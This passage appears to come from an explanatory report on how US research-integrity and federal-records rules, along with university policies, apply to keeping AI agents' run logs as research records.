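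The seven-year rule applies to evidence that a university has already secured, so it does not require a laboratory to keep its agents' logs for seven years in case someone complains. But the regulation generally allows allegations about work up to six years old, and sometimes about older work if the researcher is still using it. A team that deletes its logs after a year could therefore have to defend a paper without them for another five years.

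The regulation does not name agent logs among its examples of research records, but the list is open-ended. Guidance from the Office of Research Integrity counts as records whatever a researcher used to generate data, document results and draw conclusions, and the office asks for an audit trail of the whole study. A run log qualifies, so a university investigating the mouse study should secure it along with the meter's file. The office also prefers original files with their metadata to screenshots. This matters for logs because the time of each entry can show what people could have known before publication.

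Some universities go further than the funders. Arizona tells its researchers to keep all chat logs in case someone questions their work. The University of Illinois' *Best Practices in Using Generative AI in Research* describes archiving unedited AI outputs as an obligation. Both rules are easiest to follow with a chatbot and would have to be extended to messages between agents.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum to federal agencies, is the most detailed US document on AI records. It covers government scientists and contractors who create records on an agency's behalf, but a grant alone does not make a university laboratory subject to it.

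When a government laboratory uses AI, the prompts, outputs and audit trails are likely to be federal records if the agency captures them in its own system and uses them for official business, but using AI does not automatically create a record. A log that stays on an AI company's servers may not count, and one that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder probably does not. These distinctions make sense for an official who asks a chatbot to tidy a memo, but they suit research less well because the log of a failed run may go unread until someone challenges the result. A government laboratory should therefore capture its agents' logs in its own system from the start.

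Neither NIH nor NSF has a general rule requiring grant holders to keep or submit agents' run logs, or to have someone else replicate a result before publication. The European and British guidance requires neither. NIH comes closest by asking researchers to describe how they used AI in enough detail for reproducibility, but a team could do that without releasing any logs. Requiring logs would be far cheaper than requiring independent replication. A second laboratory may need nearly as much money and time as the first, so a funder that required replication would also have to pay for it.
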